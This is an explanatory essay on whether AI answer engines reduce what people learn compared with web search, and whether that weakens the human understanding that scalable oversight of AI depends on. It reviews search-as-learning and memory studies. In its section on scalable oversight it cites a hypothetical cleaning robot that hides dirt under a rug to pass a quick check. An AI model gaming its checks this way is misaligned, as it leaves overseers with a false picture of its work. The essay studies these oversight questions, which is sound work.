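# AI answer engines, search as learning, and the human understanding that scalable oversight relies on

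## The claim and the terms it uses

Search as learning is a research field that studies how people gain knowledge through searching, and how search systems affect that learning. *From Tool to Teacher* (Elsweiler, 2026) describes the field's starting point as the idea that searching is a mental activity through which people can pick up knowledge or skills, as well as a way to fetch documents. Most work in the field concerns searching to learn, in which a person uses a search engine to find out about a subject such as tides or tax law. A smaller part concerns learning to search, which means getting better at phrasing queries and judging sources.

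For most of the field's history, search tools returned a list of web pages. Many people now ask AI systems that write an answer. In February 2026, 42% of US adults said they use AI chatbots to search for information, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. In a 2026 survey of nine countries by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, as Abu-Fadel reported in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (2026). The figure was 24% in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, which covered six countries.

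One argument links this change to AI safety. If people stop doing the work of searching, they will understand less about the subjects they ask about, and so will notice fewer of the errors that AI systems make. Several proposals for keeping advanced AI under control rely on people noticing such errors. Each step sounds plausible, but the evidence for each comes from a different field, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

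### One question, two ways of dividing the work

Suppose a first-year pharmacy student wants to know whether ibuprofen interferes with blood pressure medicine. *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (Yang, Shin and colleagues, 2024) divides a learner's use of a search tool into four steps, taken from earlier research: formulating a query, collecting material, selecting from it, and organizing the selection into knowledge.

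With an ordinary search engine, the student types a few keywords and gets back a ranked page of links. She opens a hospital's advice page, a forum thread and the abstract of a medical review. The hospital page advises against taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Someone in the forum has taken both for years and feels fine. The review separates the tablets by class, which gives her a new term, "ACE inhibitor", so she searches again with that. After half an hour she has learned that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make several common classes of tablet less effective, including ACE inhibitors and diuretics. She has also learned that it affects calcium channel blockers much less, and that long use matters more than a single dose. The engine found most of the material, but she chose the queries, rejected the forum post and put the rest together.

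An answer engine takes the question as a whole sentence. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, describe the usual sequence. The system first fetches documents that probably contain parts of the answer, sometimes through a conventional search engine. It then puts the question and the documents together into one prompt for a large language model, the kind of AI that produces text. The model writes a self-contained answer, with citations that link its statements to the sources. Some systems also split a complicated question into several smaller queries before they fetch anything, and they tend to fetch passages instead of whole documents, as *NExT-Search* (2025) explains. (Engineers call the fetching "retrieval"; memory researchers use the same word for recalling something from one's own mind.)

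The student receives a paragraph. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search queries to several such systems. The summaries that Google places above its results averaged 83 words, and the answers from an OpenAI model with web search averaged 140. Her paragraph may well contain the whole rule, including the classes of medicine. She now only has to ask, read, and decide whether to believe what she reads. She could still do the rest of the work, since the sources are one click away, but few people do. *Answer Bubbles* cites a Pew Research Center study in which users clicked a source inside Google's AI summary in 1% of visits.

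Definitions of "answer engine" differ on whether citations are essential. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines an answer engine as one that returns a synthesized response and attributes its claims to web sources. A wider definition, which covers any AI system that replies to a question with a written synthesis instead of a list of sources, with or without links, suits questions about learning better, because a user who never opens the links is in much the same position as one who has none. ChatGPT answering from its training alone qualifies, as do Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) points out that people have to choose to open a chatbot, whereas Google shows its AI Overview above the ordinary results by default. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) found that by December 2026, 77%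 of US adults came across these summaries at least sometimes.

When the student lets the system choose and combine her sources, she is doing what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means using an external tool to reduce the mental work that a task demands. A shopping list is one example. A search engine is another, when people remember where to find a fact instead of the fact itself. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) argue that generative AI widens the range of what people can offload. Older tools mostly took over narrow, low-level tasks, whereas chatbots and answer engines take over selecting, evaluating and verifying information, and sometimes the reasoning that follows.

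The term describes where the work goes but not whether the person loses anything by it. Teachers tend to think that students do lose something. Yang and colleagues asked 75 educators which of the four steps students should keep doing themselves. The educators were most willing to let a machine collect material, but they wanted students to phrase the queries, select the material and organize it. An answer engine selects and organizes the material for its user, and often does part of the query phrasing too. However, the survey shows only what teachers believe about learning, not whether they are right.

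### Two meanings of scalable oversight

Researchers have used the phrase "scalable oversight" for two somewhat different problems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the designer of an AI system knows what good work looks like, or could find out by having a person examine it closely, but close examination takes too long to do for every training example. The paper uses an office-cleaning robot as an example. The true test of its work is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours, but the test that is quick enough to use throughout training is whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained only on the quick test could learn to hide the mess under the rug, because that also passes.

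Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used "scalable oversight" to mean the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. They use "supervise" to mean supplying the labels, reward signals or critiques that steer a model. The difficulty is one of ability, because a person could inspect the output at length and still not know whether it was right. Their example, which they take from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and which resembles the pharmacy student's question, is whether people without clinical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. Cotra calls experiments of this design "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of experts,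 who come in only at the end to judge the result.

The older meaning has recently regained some importance. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote both definitions and argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human reviewers long before that output goes beyond what experts can understand. A definition that covers both problems is that scalable oversight consists of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks where people cannot easily judge the output themselves because they lack the time or the knowledge.

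The argument about search depends on whether a reviewer lacks time or knowledge. A reviewer who is short of time can check more if she knows the subject, because she can quickly see which parts need a closer look. Any loss of understanding therefore directly reduces how much she can check. For a reviewer who lacked the knowledge from the start, methods such as debate between AI systems, or critiques that an AI writes for the human judge, are meant to compensate. It is much less clear how much she must still know for these methods to work.

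### The claim in four links

Written out in full, the claim runs through four links.

1. The work of searching causes lasting understanding. That would be wrong if people learn from what they read and the labor of finding it adds nothing. It would also be wrong if people who search hard learn more only because they were keener, or better informed, to begin with.
2. Answer engines remove that work and so reduce understanding. Against this, users might spend the half hour they save on follow-up questions, or learn more from one clear paragraph than from four muddled web pages. And some of the work may never have taken place: a person who would have read only the top result has little to lose.
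3. Less understanding means fewer errors noticed. But people also catch errors in ways that need little knowledge of the subject, for instance by comparing two sources or by spotting a contradiction inside one answer. Other errors may lie so far beyond a person that a month of diligent searching would not have exposed them.
4. The people affected, or their successors, are those whose judgment oversight uses. AI developers might instead draw their reviewers from specialists who learned the subject by other routes, or adopt methods that ask little of a reviewer's own knowledge.

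The conclusion needs all four links to hold, and any one of them can fail on its own. If each link has an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the whole chain has about a 41% chance. The size of each effect also matters. People who remember much less about a topic might notice only slightly fewer errors, and a slight drop among the general public might not appear among professional reviewers.

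A broken link in the argument would not show that human oversight is working well, either. Bodkin and colleagues worry about researchers who approve AI-written work they do not understand, and call such approval meaningless. That danger would remain even if answer engines taught people as well as the best libraries do.

### Erosion and forgone learning

"Reduced understanding" can mean two things, and the pharmacy student's first month with an answer engine illustrates the difference. On the first day, she takes a test on drug interactions without a phone or AI, marking 20 statements as true or false. Half are false. She gets 12 right, slightly better than guessing. For the next month, she asks the answer engine every question that comes up in her course, then takes a second test of equal difficulty. In this example, a month of searching and reading for herself would have brought her score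 to 16.

If she now scores 14, her knowledge gain (the difference between her scores before and after) is 2 points, but she has missed 2 more that she would otherwise have gained. If she scores 12, her ability is unchanged and she has missed 4. These missed points are forgone learning, the ability a person would have gained by doing the work but did not gain because the AI did it. If she scores 10, she has missed the same 4 points and also lost 2 that she used to have. This loss is erosion, a fall in unaided ability below the person's earlier level.

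The distinction matters because a study's design determines which harm it can detect. Testing one group of people before and after a month of AI use can show a fall in their scores, though ordinary forgetting might account for some of it. It cannot show forgone learning, because nobody in the study did the work by hand. Comparing AI users with searchers only at the end of the month shows the gap between 10 and 16, but without a first test there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from each harm. Writers on the subject often mention the two harms together. Mittal and colleagues, for example, list impaired acquisition of knowledge and skills next to deskilling in one sentence of their literature review, though they cite separate studies for each.

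For oversight, the two harms affect different people. Erosion threatens those who already have the skill, such as the senior engineer who reviews AI-written code today. Forgone learning mainly affects students, who have less skill to lose and more still to learn. Its effect would show up years later, when AI developers look for new reviewers and find fewer people who ever became good at the work, even if no one in that generation had got worse at anything.

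### Unaided and assisted error detection

All of the student's scores so far measure unaided error detection, which is how well a person tells correct from incorrect material with no AI available. If she took the second sheet again with the answer engine open, she might get 18. That score would measure assisted error detection, which is the same skill with an AI's answer, critique or argument in view. If the answer engine's company releases a better model in the third week, her assisted score goes up while her unaided score stays the same, and a teacher who saw only the assisted score would think she was making excellent progress.

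Assistance can also lead to overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Suppose the answer engine tells her that ibuprofen interferes mainly with calcium channel blockers and hardly at all with ACE inhibitors, when the reverse is true. Whether she accepts this may depend on what she knew before she read the answer, so her unaided ability can matter even when she always has assistance.

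Whether assisted or unaided ability is the better measure for oversight depends on the arrangement. A judge who reads AI-written critiques has help by design, so the assisted score is the natural one to use. In the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, the people responsible for a piece of AI research must explain it to an auditor without using AI during the review, so unaided ability is the relevant measure. Unaided ability also matters more if the AI helper and the system under review tend to make the same mistakes, because the helper will then approve the errors that the reviewer most needs to catch.

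An unaided test can measure two things. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) separates learning that a particular claim is false (object-level learning) from learning how to check claims (metalearning). To tell them apart, a test has to include claims that the person has not seen before. If the pharmacy student remembers the corrected answer about ibuprofen, she will catch that error the next time she sees it. But to catch a similar error about a drug she has never looked up, she would need to have learned to ask which class of medicine a warning applies to and where the warning comes from.

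## How searching the web leads to learning

The argument starts from the claim that the work of searching causes lasting understanding. Researchers in search as learning usually study this by giving people a topic, recording what they type and click, and testing them before and after. People in these studies learn, but it is much harder to tell how much of that learning comes from searching rather than from reading the pages.

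### The steps of a search session

*The Search as Learning Spaceship* (von Hoyer, Hoppe and colleagues, 2022) follows an imaginary 14-year-old, Louise, who searches the web because she has to write a short essay on how thunderstorms and lightning form. To form a query, she has to recall what she already knows, which is some school physics and a television show that linked lightning to friction between clouds. She also has to decide what she wants to find out. Models of self-directed learning treat both steps as preparation for taking in anything new.

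The engine returns a ranked list with popular videos at the top. Louise has little to judge the results by except titles, website names and snippets (the lines of text beneath each link), so scanning the list is practice in predicting which sources will be useful. She is not very good at it. Her first choice turns out to be storm footage set to dramatic music, and later she picks one text page over another because the website's name sounds familiar.

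After the failed video, she goes back to the search box and adds the word "friction". The new results include several pages that explain lightning to children. Reformulating a query might teach a searcher vocabulary and show her the gaps in her knowledge. Some evidence on vocabulary comes from search logs. *Assessing Learning Outcomes in Web Search* (Collins-Thompson, Rieh and colleagues, 2016) describes a study in which a significant share of the new words in people's later queries came from snippets and pages they had just seen.

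Louise then opens two instructional videos, watches them carefully and takes notes. Most of the facts in her essay will come from this step. She also has to combine the videos with the text page, which psychologists call multiple text comprehension. If one source gives the cause as friction between clouds and another as ice particles colliding inside a single cloud, she has to notice the disagreement and decide which to believe. Comparing sources is the part of searching most like finding an error in an AI's answer.

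She stops when she feels she has enough for the essay, but she may be wrong. Von Hoyer and colleagues cite evidence that people who look up answers with a search engine overestimate what they know. They also cite a study in which people became more confident in their wrong answers after a short search.

### How researchers measure knowledge gain

The systematic review *Learning assessments in search-as-learning* (Urgo and Arguello, 2022) identified nine types of test. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark and to compare between groups, but they miss anything a person learned that the questions don't cover. Essays and summaries catch more, though they take longer to mark and two graders may disagree. They also have a weakness that matters for error detection. Urgo and Arguello point out that an essay listing arguments for and against a proposition shows that the writer remembers the arguments,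 but does not reliably show that she can tell good ones from bad ones.

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026) asked people to list arguments on a debated topic before and after looking it up. They had planned to subtract one count from the other, but most people did not repeat their earlier arguments in the second list, so the difference was meaningless. The researchers counted new arguments instead.

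A plain difference in scores also leaves less room for people who start well. Someone who begins at 9 out of 10 can gain only one point. Several studies therefore divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalized gain = (post-test score − pre-test score) / (maximum score − pre-test score)

Normalized gain is the share of the available points that a person gains. Someone whose score rises from 4 to 7 out of 10 has a normalized gain of (7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.5. Someone who goes from 8 to 9 also gets 0.5, after learning only one item. *Contrasting search as a learning activity with instructor-designed learning* (Moraes, Putra and Hauff, 2018) uses a version called realized potential learning, which is calculated item by item and counts any fall in knowledge as zero, so it cannot detect when a search leaves someone more confused than before.

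Most of these tests are given right after the search. Urgo and Arguello list long-term retention and transfer (using what one has learned in a new situation) among the subjects the field has neglected. One study, *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024), did include a delay. Its participants studied on three days and returned for another session two weeks later. An immediate test cannot distinguish understanding from memory of a recently read phrase, and a reviewer of AI output needs knowledge that lasts for months or years.

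### What people gain from a session

In *Analyzing Knowledge Gain of Users in Informational Search Sessions on the Web*, Gadiraju, Yu and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to each search for information on one of ten topics. About 70% of the 420 people in the final sample scored higher afterwards. Gains were larger among people who spent more time active on web pages and among those whose queries contained more complex words.

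*Predicting User Knowledge Gain in Informational Search Sessions* (Yu, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2018) describes a later, similar study by much of the same team, with 468 people and 11 topics, from carpenter bees to HIV. Each person marked statements about a topic as true, false or "I don't know", searched for as long as they liked, and then took a final test. The average score rose from 41% to 59%. Sessions averaged about five minutes, two queries and five pages.

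Yu and colleagues compared about 70 features of each session with the person's knowledge gain. The table shows some of the correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| What the searcher did | Correlation with knowledge gain |
|---|---|
| Longest active time on a single page | 0.31 |
| Total active time on pages | 0.24 |
| Average complexity of query words | 0.09 |
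| Number of queries | 0.05 |
| Number of different pages opened | 0.03 |
| Clicks on search results | −0.01 |
| Length of the session | −0.02 |

Reading time was the measure most clearly correlated with learning, but even the strongest of these correlations accounted for only about 9% of the variation in how much people learned. People who typed more queries or opened more pages learned hardly any more than others. The use of complex words in queries, which had looked promising in the earlier study, was only very weakly linked to learning.

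Some of the 18-point rise may come from guessing rather than learning. Before the first test, the researchers asked people not to guess and told them that their answers would not affect their pay. In the final test, people could earn a bonus for accuracy. An "I don't know" counted as wrong, whereas a guess between true and false is right about half the time. A person who answered "I don't know" to 8 of 20 statements at first, and guessed all 8 at the end, would gain about 4 correct answers, or 20 percentage points, without having learned anything. Gadiraju and colleagues found that gains rose with the share of "I don't know" answers in the first test (a correlation of 0.72), but both learning and guessing would produce that pattern. Yu and colleagues had no comparison group that took both tests without searching, which could have shown how much of the rise came from guessing.

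Topics are also hard to compare because people knew more about some than others before searching. People who looked up Orcas Island, in Washington State, started at 35% and gained an average of 31 points, while those who looked up HIV started at 66% and gained 5. Dividing each average gain by the room for improvement gives 0.47 and 0.16, which reduces a nearly sixfold difference to a threefold one.

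Results differ somewhat in longer sessions. For *Exploring Users' Learning Gains within Search Sessions*, Roy, Moraes and Hauff (2020) had 64 people search for 20 minutes and tested them every five. Beginners learned fastest at the start, while the 11 people who already knew something about their topic gained most towards the end. The number of queries and reading time were the two best predictors of learning. Roy and colleagues doubted whether the weak correlations from five-minute sessions would hold in longer ones, and their result gives some reason for that doubt. However, participants saw the same ten terms in every test, so unlike ordinary searchers, they knew what to look up next. Repeated testing can also strengthen memory by itself.

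### Whether the searching causes the learning

Good searching may result from knowledge as much as it produces it. Collins-Thompson and colleagues summarize earlier research finding that students who know little about a topic tend to use fewer, broader and vaguer search terms. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about a field wrote longer queries (a correlation of 0.34). The better-informed participants in the 20-minute sessions also typed more queries early on and spent longer reading. Interest could have a similar effect. A curious person may read more slowly, try more searches and remember more, but would probably learn well from a textbook too.

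Collins-Thompson and colleagues controlled how much querying each person could do, which makes it possible to test whether querying itself helps people learn. Their 42 participants, mostly graduate students, researched two term-paper topics, cleaning up oil spills and government policy on open data. Twelve had to choose one query from a list and work with its results. Fifteen could go on to write their own queries. Another fifteen could do that too, and saw results chosen to cover a range of subtopics. Everyone then answered six written questions on each topic. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the groups, although the one-query group should have learned least if forming queries teaches people a great deal.

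The researchers nevertheless concluded that the diverse results supported learning best. They based this on a separate rating, from 0 to 2, of what people wrote about the topic before and after the search. On oil spills, the group with diverse results rose by 1.2 and the single-query group by only 0.41. But the group with diverse results had known the least beforehand, starting at 0.2, while the single-query group started at 1.08. After the search, all three groups scored almost the same, between 1.4 and 1.53.

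The evidence that querying helps is stronger for the open data topic. There, 67% of people who wrote their own queries gained conceptual knowledge, meaning they grasped themes and connections as well as facts, compared with 20% of the single-query group. The difference in average gain was not statistically significant, but with 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

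Reading time again correlated with higher scores in this experiment (0.44 and 0.39 on the two topics). Prior knowledge and interest do not seem to explain this, because neither was related to how long people spent on each document. Diligence might explain it, since people who wrote longer answers scored much higher, and conscientious people could both read slowly and write at length.

Moraes and colleagues compared searching with material a teacher had prepared. They randomly assigned 151 people to different ways of learning about subjects such as anesthesia or radioactive decay, and tested them on ten technical terms. People who searched for at least 20 minutes had an average normalized gain of 0.30, compared with 0.37 for those who watched a lecture video, typically for about 11 minutes. The difference was not statistically significant, but the viewers took about half the time. The viewers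 also had an advantage, because the researchers had picked the terms from the videos and a searcher might never come across some of them.

People who watched the video and then searched learned the most, with gains of 0.50 and 0.52 in two versions of this setup. Perhaps searching works well once a person has the outline of a subject. However, they also spent much longer on the topic than people who only watched the video, and no group spent that extra time on further reading or a second viewing. People who searched in pairs had the lowest gain, 0.25. They also spent the least time reading, because they used some of their session to coordinate with each other.

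People can learn from web pages without searching. Moraes and colleagues describe experiments by Rohail Syed and Kevyn Collins-Thompson in which participants read a fixed list of documents instead of using a search engine. Participants learned more from lists the researchers had optimized for learning than from lists produced by standard ranking methods. So for vocabulary tested immediately, someone else can choose the documents, and a good selection may even help.

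Vakkari and Huuskonen, whose results Collins-Thompson and colleagues report, found that medical students who put more effort into searching did not get better search results but did better at the task the search was for. This is the best hint that the effort itself teaches something, although hard-working students may also do better work for other reasons.

### Searching to check a claim

Knowing more about a topic helps a reviewer mainly if it lets her spot what is false. For this purpose, media literacy teachers recommend lateral reading, which means leaving a page to search for what others say about it. Nieman Lab describes this as opening new tabs to look for confirmation or debunking instead of scrolling further down. The reasoning is that a page can be wrong and still look convincing to someone who reads nothing else.

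Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested a loose version of this advice in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*. In one experiment, 3,006 people rated the accuracy of recently published news stories, and the researchers encouraged some of them to search online for evidence. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, those people were 19% more likely to rate false claims as true than people who did not search. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 people would believe a false story without searching, about 36 in 100 would believe it after searching. Four repeats of the experiment gave consistent results.

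The effect was concentrated among people whose search engines returned low-quality information. Some of them may have got these results because their queries repeated a false story's wording, which is likely to bring up sites that repeat the story. A very new story may also have few rebuttals online. Aslett and colleagues also found that searching raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but the evidence that it did so for true stories from mainstream sources was inconsistent. Searching therefore seems to have made people more willing to believe stories from low-quality sources, whether the stories were true or false.

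Years of searching may not train people to catch errors, because practice helps most when it comes with reliable feedback, and a search engine does not always provide that. For example, someone who finds three sites repeating a false story will conclude that the story is true and that her way of checking works.

Still, the experiments measured how people judged stories they had just looked up, not whether long experience of searching had improved their judgment. Encouraging people to search is also different from teaching them lateral reading, which includes deciding whose opinion of a page to trust. And fresh stories from unreliable sites are hard to check by searching, but the pharmacy student who looks up ibuprofen will find plenty of sound medical pages, and searching may well correct her mistakes.

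### The evidence for each step

Reading the pages is the step with the best evidence of contributing to learning. In both crowdworker studies, the one with 20-minute sessions and the one on oil spills and open data, people who read for longer tended to learn more. But participants chose how long to read, so a causal effect is plausible but unproven. Seeing the right words on a page is also not enough, since Moraes and colleagues found that whether a test term had appeared in the snippets and documents a person saw did not predict whether the person learned it.

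The evidence on whether forming queries helps people learn is mixed, and the only experiment that restricted queries was too small to rule out a useful effect. People do pick up vocabulary as they search. Gadiraju and colleagues found that last queries were longer than first ones and contained more distinct words. But people could have learned those words from the pages they read, without learning anything from typing queries. Yu and colleagues found almost no relationship between knowledge gain and the total time people spent on results pages (0.04). Their tests covered only the topic, so this result is little evidence about whether scanning results improves a person's judgment of sources.

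The same gap affects comparing sources, the step closest to error detection. In Yu and colleagues' data, people who visited more websites did not learn more (−0.03). On the open data topic, Collins-Thompson and colleagues found that people shown diverse results felt better able to piece the information together, but the three groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. A test of separate facts or definitions would miss most of what comparison might teach, such as the habit of noticing when two pages contradict each other.

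## What memory research says about effort and retention

Studies of search sessions mostly record how hard people chose to work and test them minutes later. Memory researchers have long run experiments that control how hard each person works and wait days before the test. Most of the theory behind the claim about answer engines comes from these experiments. But nearly all of them had students learn short texts or lists of words, so applying the results to search means assuming they also hold there.

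### Recall, generation and desirable difficulties

The testing effect is the finding that people remember material longer if they practice recalling it than if they reread it. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about the sun or sea otters. One group read it in four five-minute periods. Another read it in three periods and then wrote down everything they could remember. The third group read it in one period and then wrote down what they could remember three times, without feedback. Half of each group took a final test five minutes later, and the other half took it a week later.

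| How people studied | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 71% | 61% |

The first group read the passage about 14 times, and the third group 3.4 times. The extra reading helped on a test five minutes later but not on one a week later. Students who only read were the most confident that they would remember the passage after a week, so both their own judgment and an immediate test would have favored the method that worked worst over that week. In a companion experiment that compared one rereading with one attempt at recall, rereading led at first, but recall was already ahead after two days (68% to 54%).

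Psychologists often express such gaps as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. After a week, the gap between the first and third groups was 1.26 standard deviations. Effects in teaching are smaller, averaging 0.56 in a meta-analysis by Schwieren and colleagues, according to *Re-examining the testing effect as a learning strategy* (Mayrhofer, Kuhbandner and Frischholz, 2023).

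Rereading is a weak comparison, though. In 2011, Jeffrey Karpicke and Janell Blunt compared recall with concept mapping, in which students draw a diagram of the ideas in a text with the text in front of them. A week later, the students who had practiced recall scored 67% and the mappers 45%. The mappers did not do significantly better than students who had just reread the text. However, the recall group also had five extra minutes to study the text between two attempts at recall. Mayrhofer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 230 people and added a group that drew maps and then spent five minutes memorizing them. On factual questions, the recall group scored 73% and the ordinary mappers 59%, but the mappers who also memorized their maps scored 70%, not significantly different from the recall group's score. Mayrhofer and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which practicing recall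 beat other ways of actively working on the material by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

That objection does not apply to Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, where the students who only read had far more time with the text. So recall clearly beats rereading for retention over a week, but it may have little advantage over other kinds of active study, which could include searching.

A related finding, the generation effect, is that people remember what they produce better than what they read. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed it in 1978 with pairs of words. Some people read a pair such as "rapid – fast", while others saw "rapid – f___" and were told to fill in a synonym. Those who filled in the words remembered them better than those who read them. In 2007, Bertsch and colleagues combined 86 studies of the effect and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. Unlike the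 testing effect, the generation effect shows up within minutes.

Guessing an answer before seeing it can help people remember it, even when the guess is wrong. This is called the pretesting effect. *How to Make the Internet a More Effective Learning Tool* (Giebl, 2023) describes an experiment by Nate Kornell and colleagues with 60 pairs of loosely related words, such as "whale – mammal". For half of the pairs, people saw both words for 13 seconds. For the rest, they saw the first word for 8 seconds while they guessed the second, and then saw both for 5 seconds. Most guesses were wrong, but people later remembered these pairs better than the ones they had only studied. Guessing may make people curious about the answer, show them that they don't know it, or bring to mind related ideas that they can connect to the answer.

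Elizabeth and Robert Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, group these findings under the term "desirable difficulties", meaning conditions that make learning harder at the time but improve later retention or transfer. Other examples are spreading study over several days and mixing topics instead of finishing them one by one. Because the term covers several techniques, it has no effect size of its own. In a 2011 chapter that Giebl quotes, the Bjorks warn that when you look up something you could have worked out or remembered, "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity". They add that a difficulty is no longer desirable if learners know too little to overcome it.

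### Two meanings of "retrieval"

Recalling a fact and fetching a document are both called "retrieval", but searching often takes the place of the recall practice that Roediger and Karpicke studied. A pharmacy student who half remembers which blood pressure tablets interact badly with ibuprofen, and types the question into Google, has skipped the attempt to recall. The psychologist Benjamin Storm told UC Santa Cruz (2018), where he works, that people who get used to Google draw on their own memories less often and so miss out on learning.

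If Storm is right, a person who switches from a search engine to an answer engine loses little recall practice, because search engine users already do little of it. The testing effect is a reason not to look things up too soon, whether in a chatbot, on Google or in a textbook. It doesn't show that one way of looking things up is worse than another unless we also assume that the work of searching affects memory much as generating an answer does.

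The premise is more plausible for some steps of a search than for others. Choosing the words of a query can require people to recall what they already know. Scanning a page of results mostly requires them to recognize something useful. McDaniel, Roediger and McDermott note in *Generalizing test-enhanced learning from the laboratory to the classroom* that tests of recognition generally strengthen memory less than tests that require people to produce the answer. Reconciling two pages that disagree looks most like generation, because the searcher has to produce a conclusion that neither page contains.

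### The Google effect

The best-known research on search engines and memory does not test this premise. *Google Effects on Memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) reports four experiments on how people remember when they can count on a computer. In one, people typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. In general, people who expected to have access to information later were worse at recalling it and better at recalling where to find it. This became known as the Google effect.

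Another of the four experiments has a poor replication record. It tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, then named the color in which various words appeared. After hard questions they were slower to name the color of words such as "Google" and "browser", presumably because the meaning of those words distracted them. Camerer and colleagues repeated this in 2018 as part of a project that tried to replicate 21 prominent social science studies, and found no significant effect. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a database of replications, gives p-values of 0.26 after the first round of data collection and 0.45 after both rounds. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.)

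Sparrow objected that the replication differed from her experiment in several ways. For instance, it repeated words within a block, and people had to remember one six-digit number for a whole block instead of a new number for each word. Hesselmann (2020) took those objections into account in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* and again found no evidence of the effect. After hard questions, people named the colors of computer words about as fast as those of other words (821 and 825 milliseconds). The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

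Those failures concern what comes to mind after a hard question. The finding that people remember less of what a computer will save has held up better, though *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information* (Schooler and Storm, 2021) found the effect only when people had first had some practice showing them that the saving worked. Saving can also free up memory for other things. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) replicated an earlier finding that people who save one set of material learn the next set better, though in one experiment they remembered less of what they had saved.

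The Google effect is little help in predicting whether people remember more from a search engine or a chatbot, because it depends on people expecting to find the information again, and they can expect that equally of both. The effect would differ only if people found one easier to go back to, or trusted it more to give the same answer twice.

### Feeling knowledgeable after a search

People may also overestimate how much they know after searching. In a 2015 study by Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil, summarized by the British Psychological Society, 202 people considered questions such as why golf balls have dimples, and only one group looked up the answers online. Everyone then rated how well they could answer unrelated questions, such as how tornadoes form. The group that had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

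WVTF's *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (2015) reports that the researchers checked some simpler explanations. The two groups' ratings of their own knowledge did not differ before the task, so the searchers were not just more confident to begin with. In a further experiment, the researchers tried to make sure that both groups saw exactly the same information.

Searching does not always produce this illusion. Eliseev (2022), in *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, found that searching raised people's confidence in their knowledge when it felt smooth and lowered it when it felt awkward. An answer engine is usually smoother to use than a list of links, so this result suggests that it would leave people more confident. This would matter to a reviewer, because people who feel that they understand a subject have less reason to check what they read about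 it. But these studies measured confidence, and a person can be overconfident about one subject and still have learned about another.

### Whether searching works like generation

A better test of the premise compares searching for an answer with simply being given it. Giebl and colleagues did this with trivia questions. Students typed some of the questions into Google and copied down the answers they found. For other questions, they saw the answer on the screen immediately. They then played Tetris for ten minutes before taking a memory test.

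With hard questions, searching made no significant difference to recall in two experiments (39% after searching against 38% after being shown the answer, then 36% against 38%). In a third experiment, with 223 students, recall was higher after searching (52% against 46%). Giebl also cites a 2020 study by Storm and colleagues, in which people remembered trivia answers better after finding them on Google than after copying them from the screen.

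Other results go the opposite way. The Hechinger Report describes *Information without knowledge*, a 2021 paper in which people who searched the internet learned less than people who read the same information on a screen. The researchers confirmed that the searchers had found the information, and the searchers were at least as confident as the readers that they had mastered it. Eliseev also found no benefit from searching, and found that it could impair learning when it interrupted people taking in new material.

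The evidence on the premise is therefore mixed, and it comes from easy searches. Giebl's students typed each question word for word and looked for a single fact, so they did not have to think up a query or weigh one source against another. Those are the steps an answer engine's users avoid. These experiments show that merely looking something up has a small and unreliable effect on memory, but they don't show whether half an hour of comparing medical pages would do more.

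Thinking before searching has a more consistent effect. In the same experiments, students had to spend at least five seconds trying to answer some of the hard questions before they could use Google. In all four experiments, they later recalled more of those answers than of the ones they had looked up immediately (44% against 35% in the first experiment and 59% against 52% in the last). Thinking first made little difference with easy questions, probably because the answers came to mind anyway. About four in five students said they normally go straight to the internet.

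Giebl and colleagues also tried a harder task. They taught 240 students some basic programming and set them a problem that required concepts they had not yet met. One group worked on it for four minutes, then had six minutes with a web page explaining those concepts. The other group had the page for all ten minutes. Nobody in the first group solved the problem unaided, but that group scored 56% on a multiple-choice test afterward, compared with 50% for the other group. The questions asked students to apply the concepts to new cases, so the benefit extended beyond remembering a phrase. However, the test came only ten minutes later, and none of these experiments shows that the advantage lasts.

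### When a supplied solution teaches more

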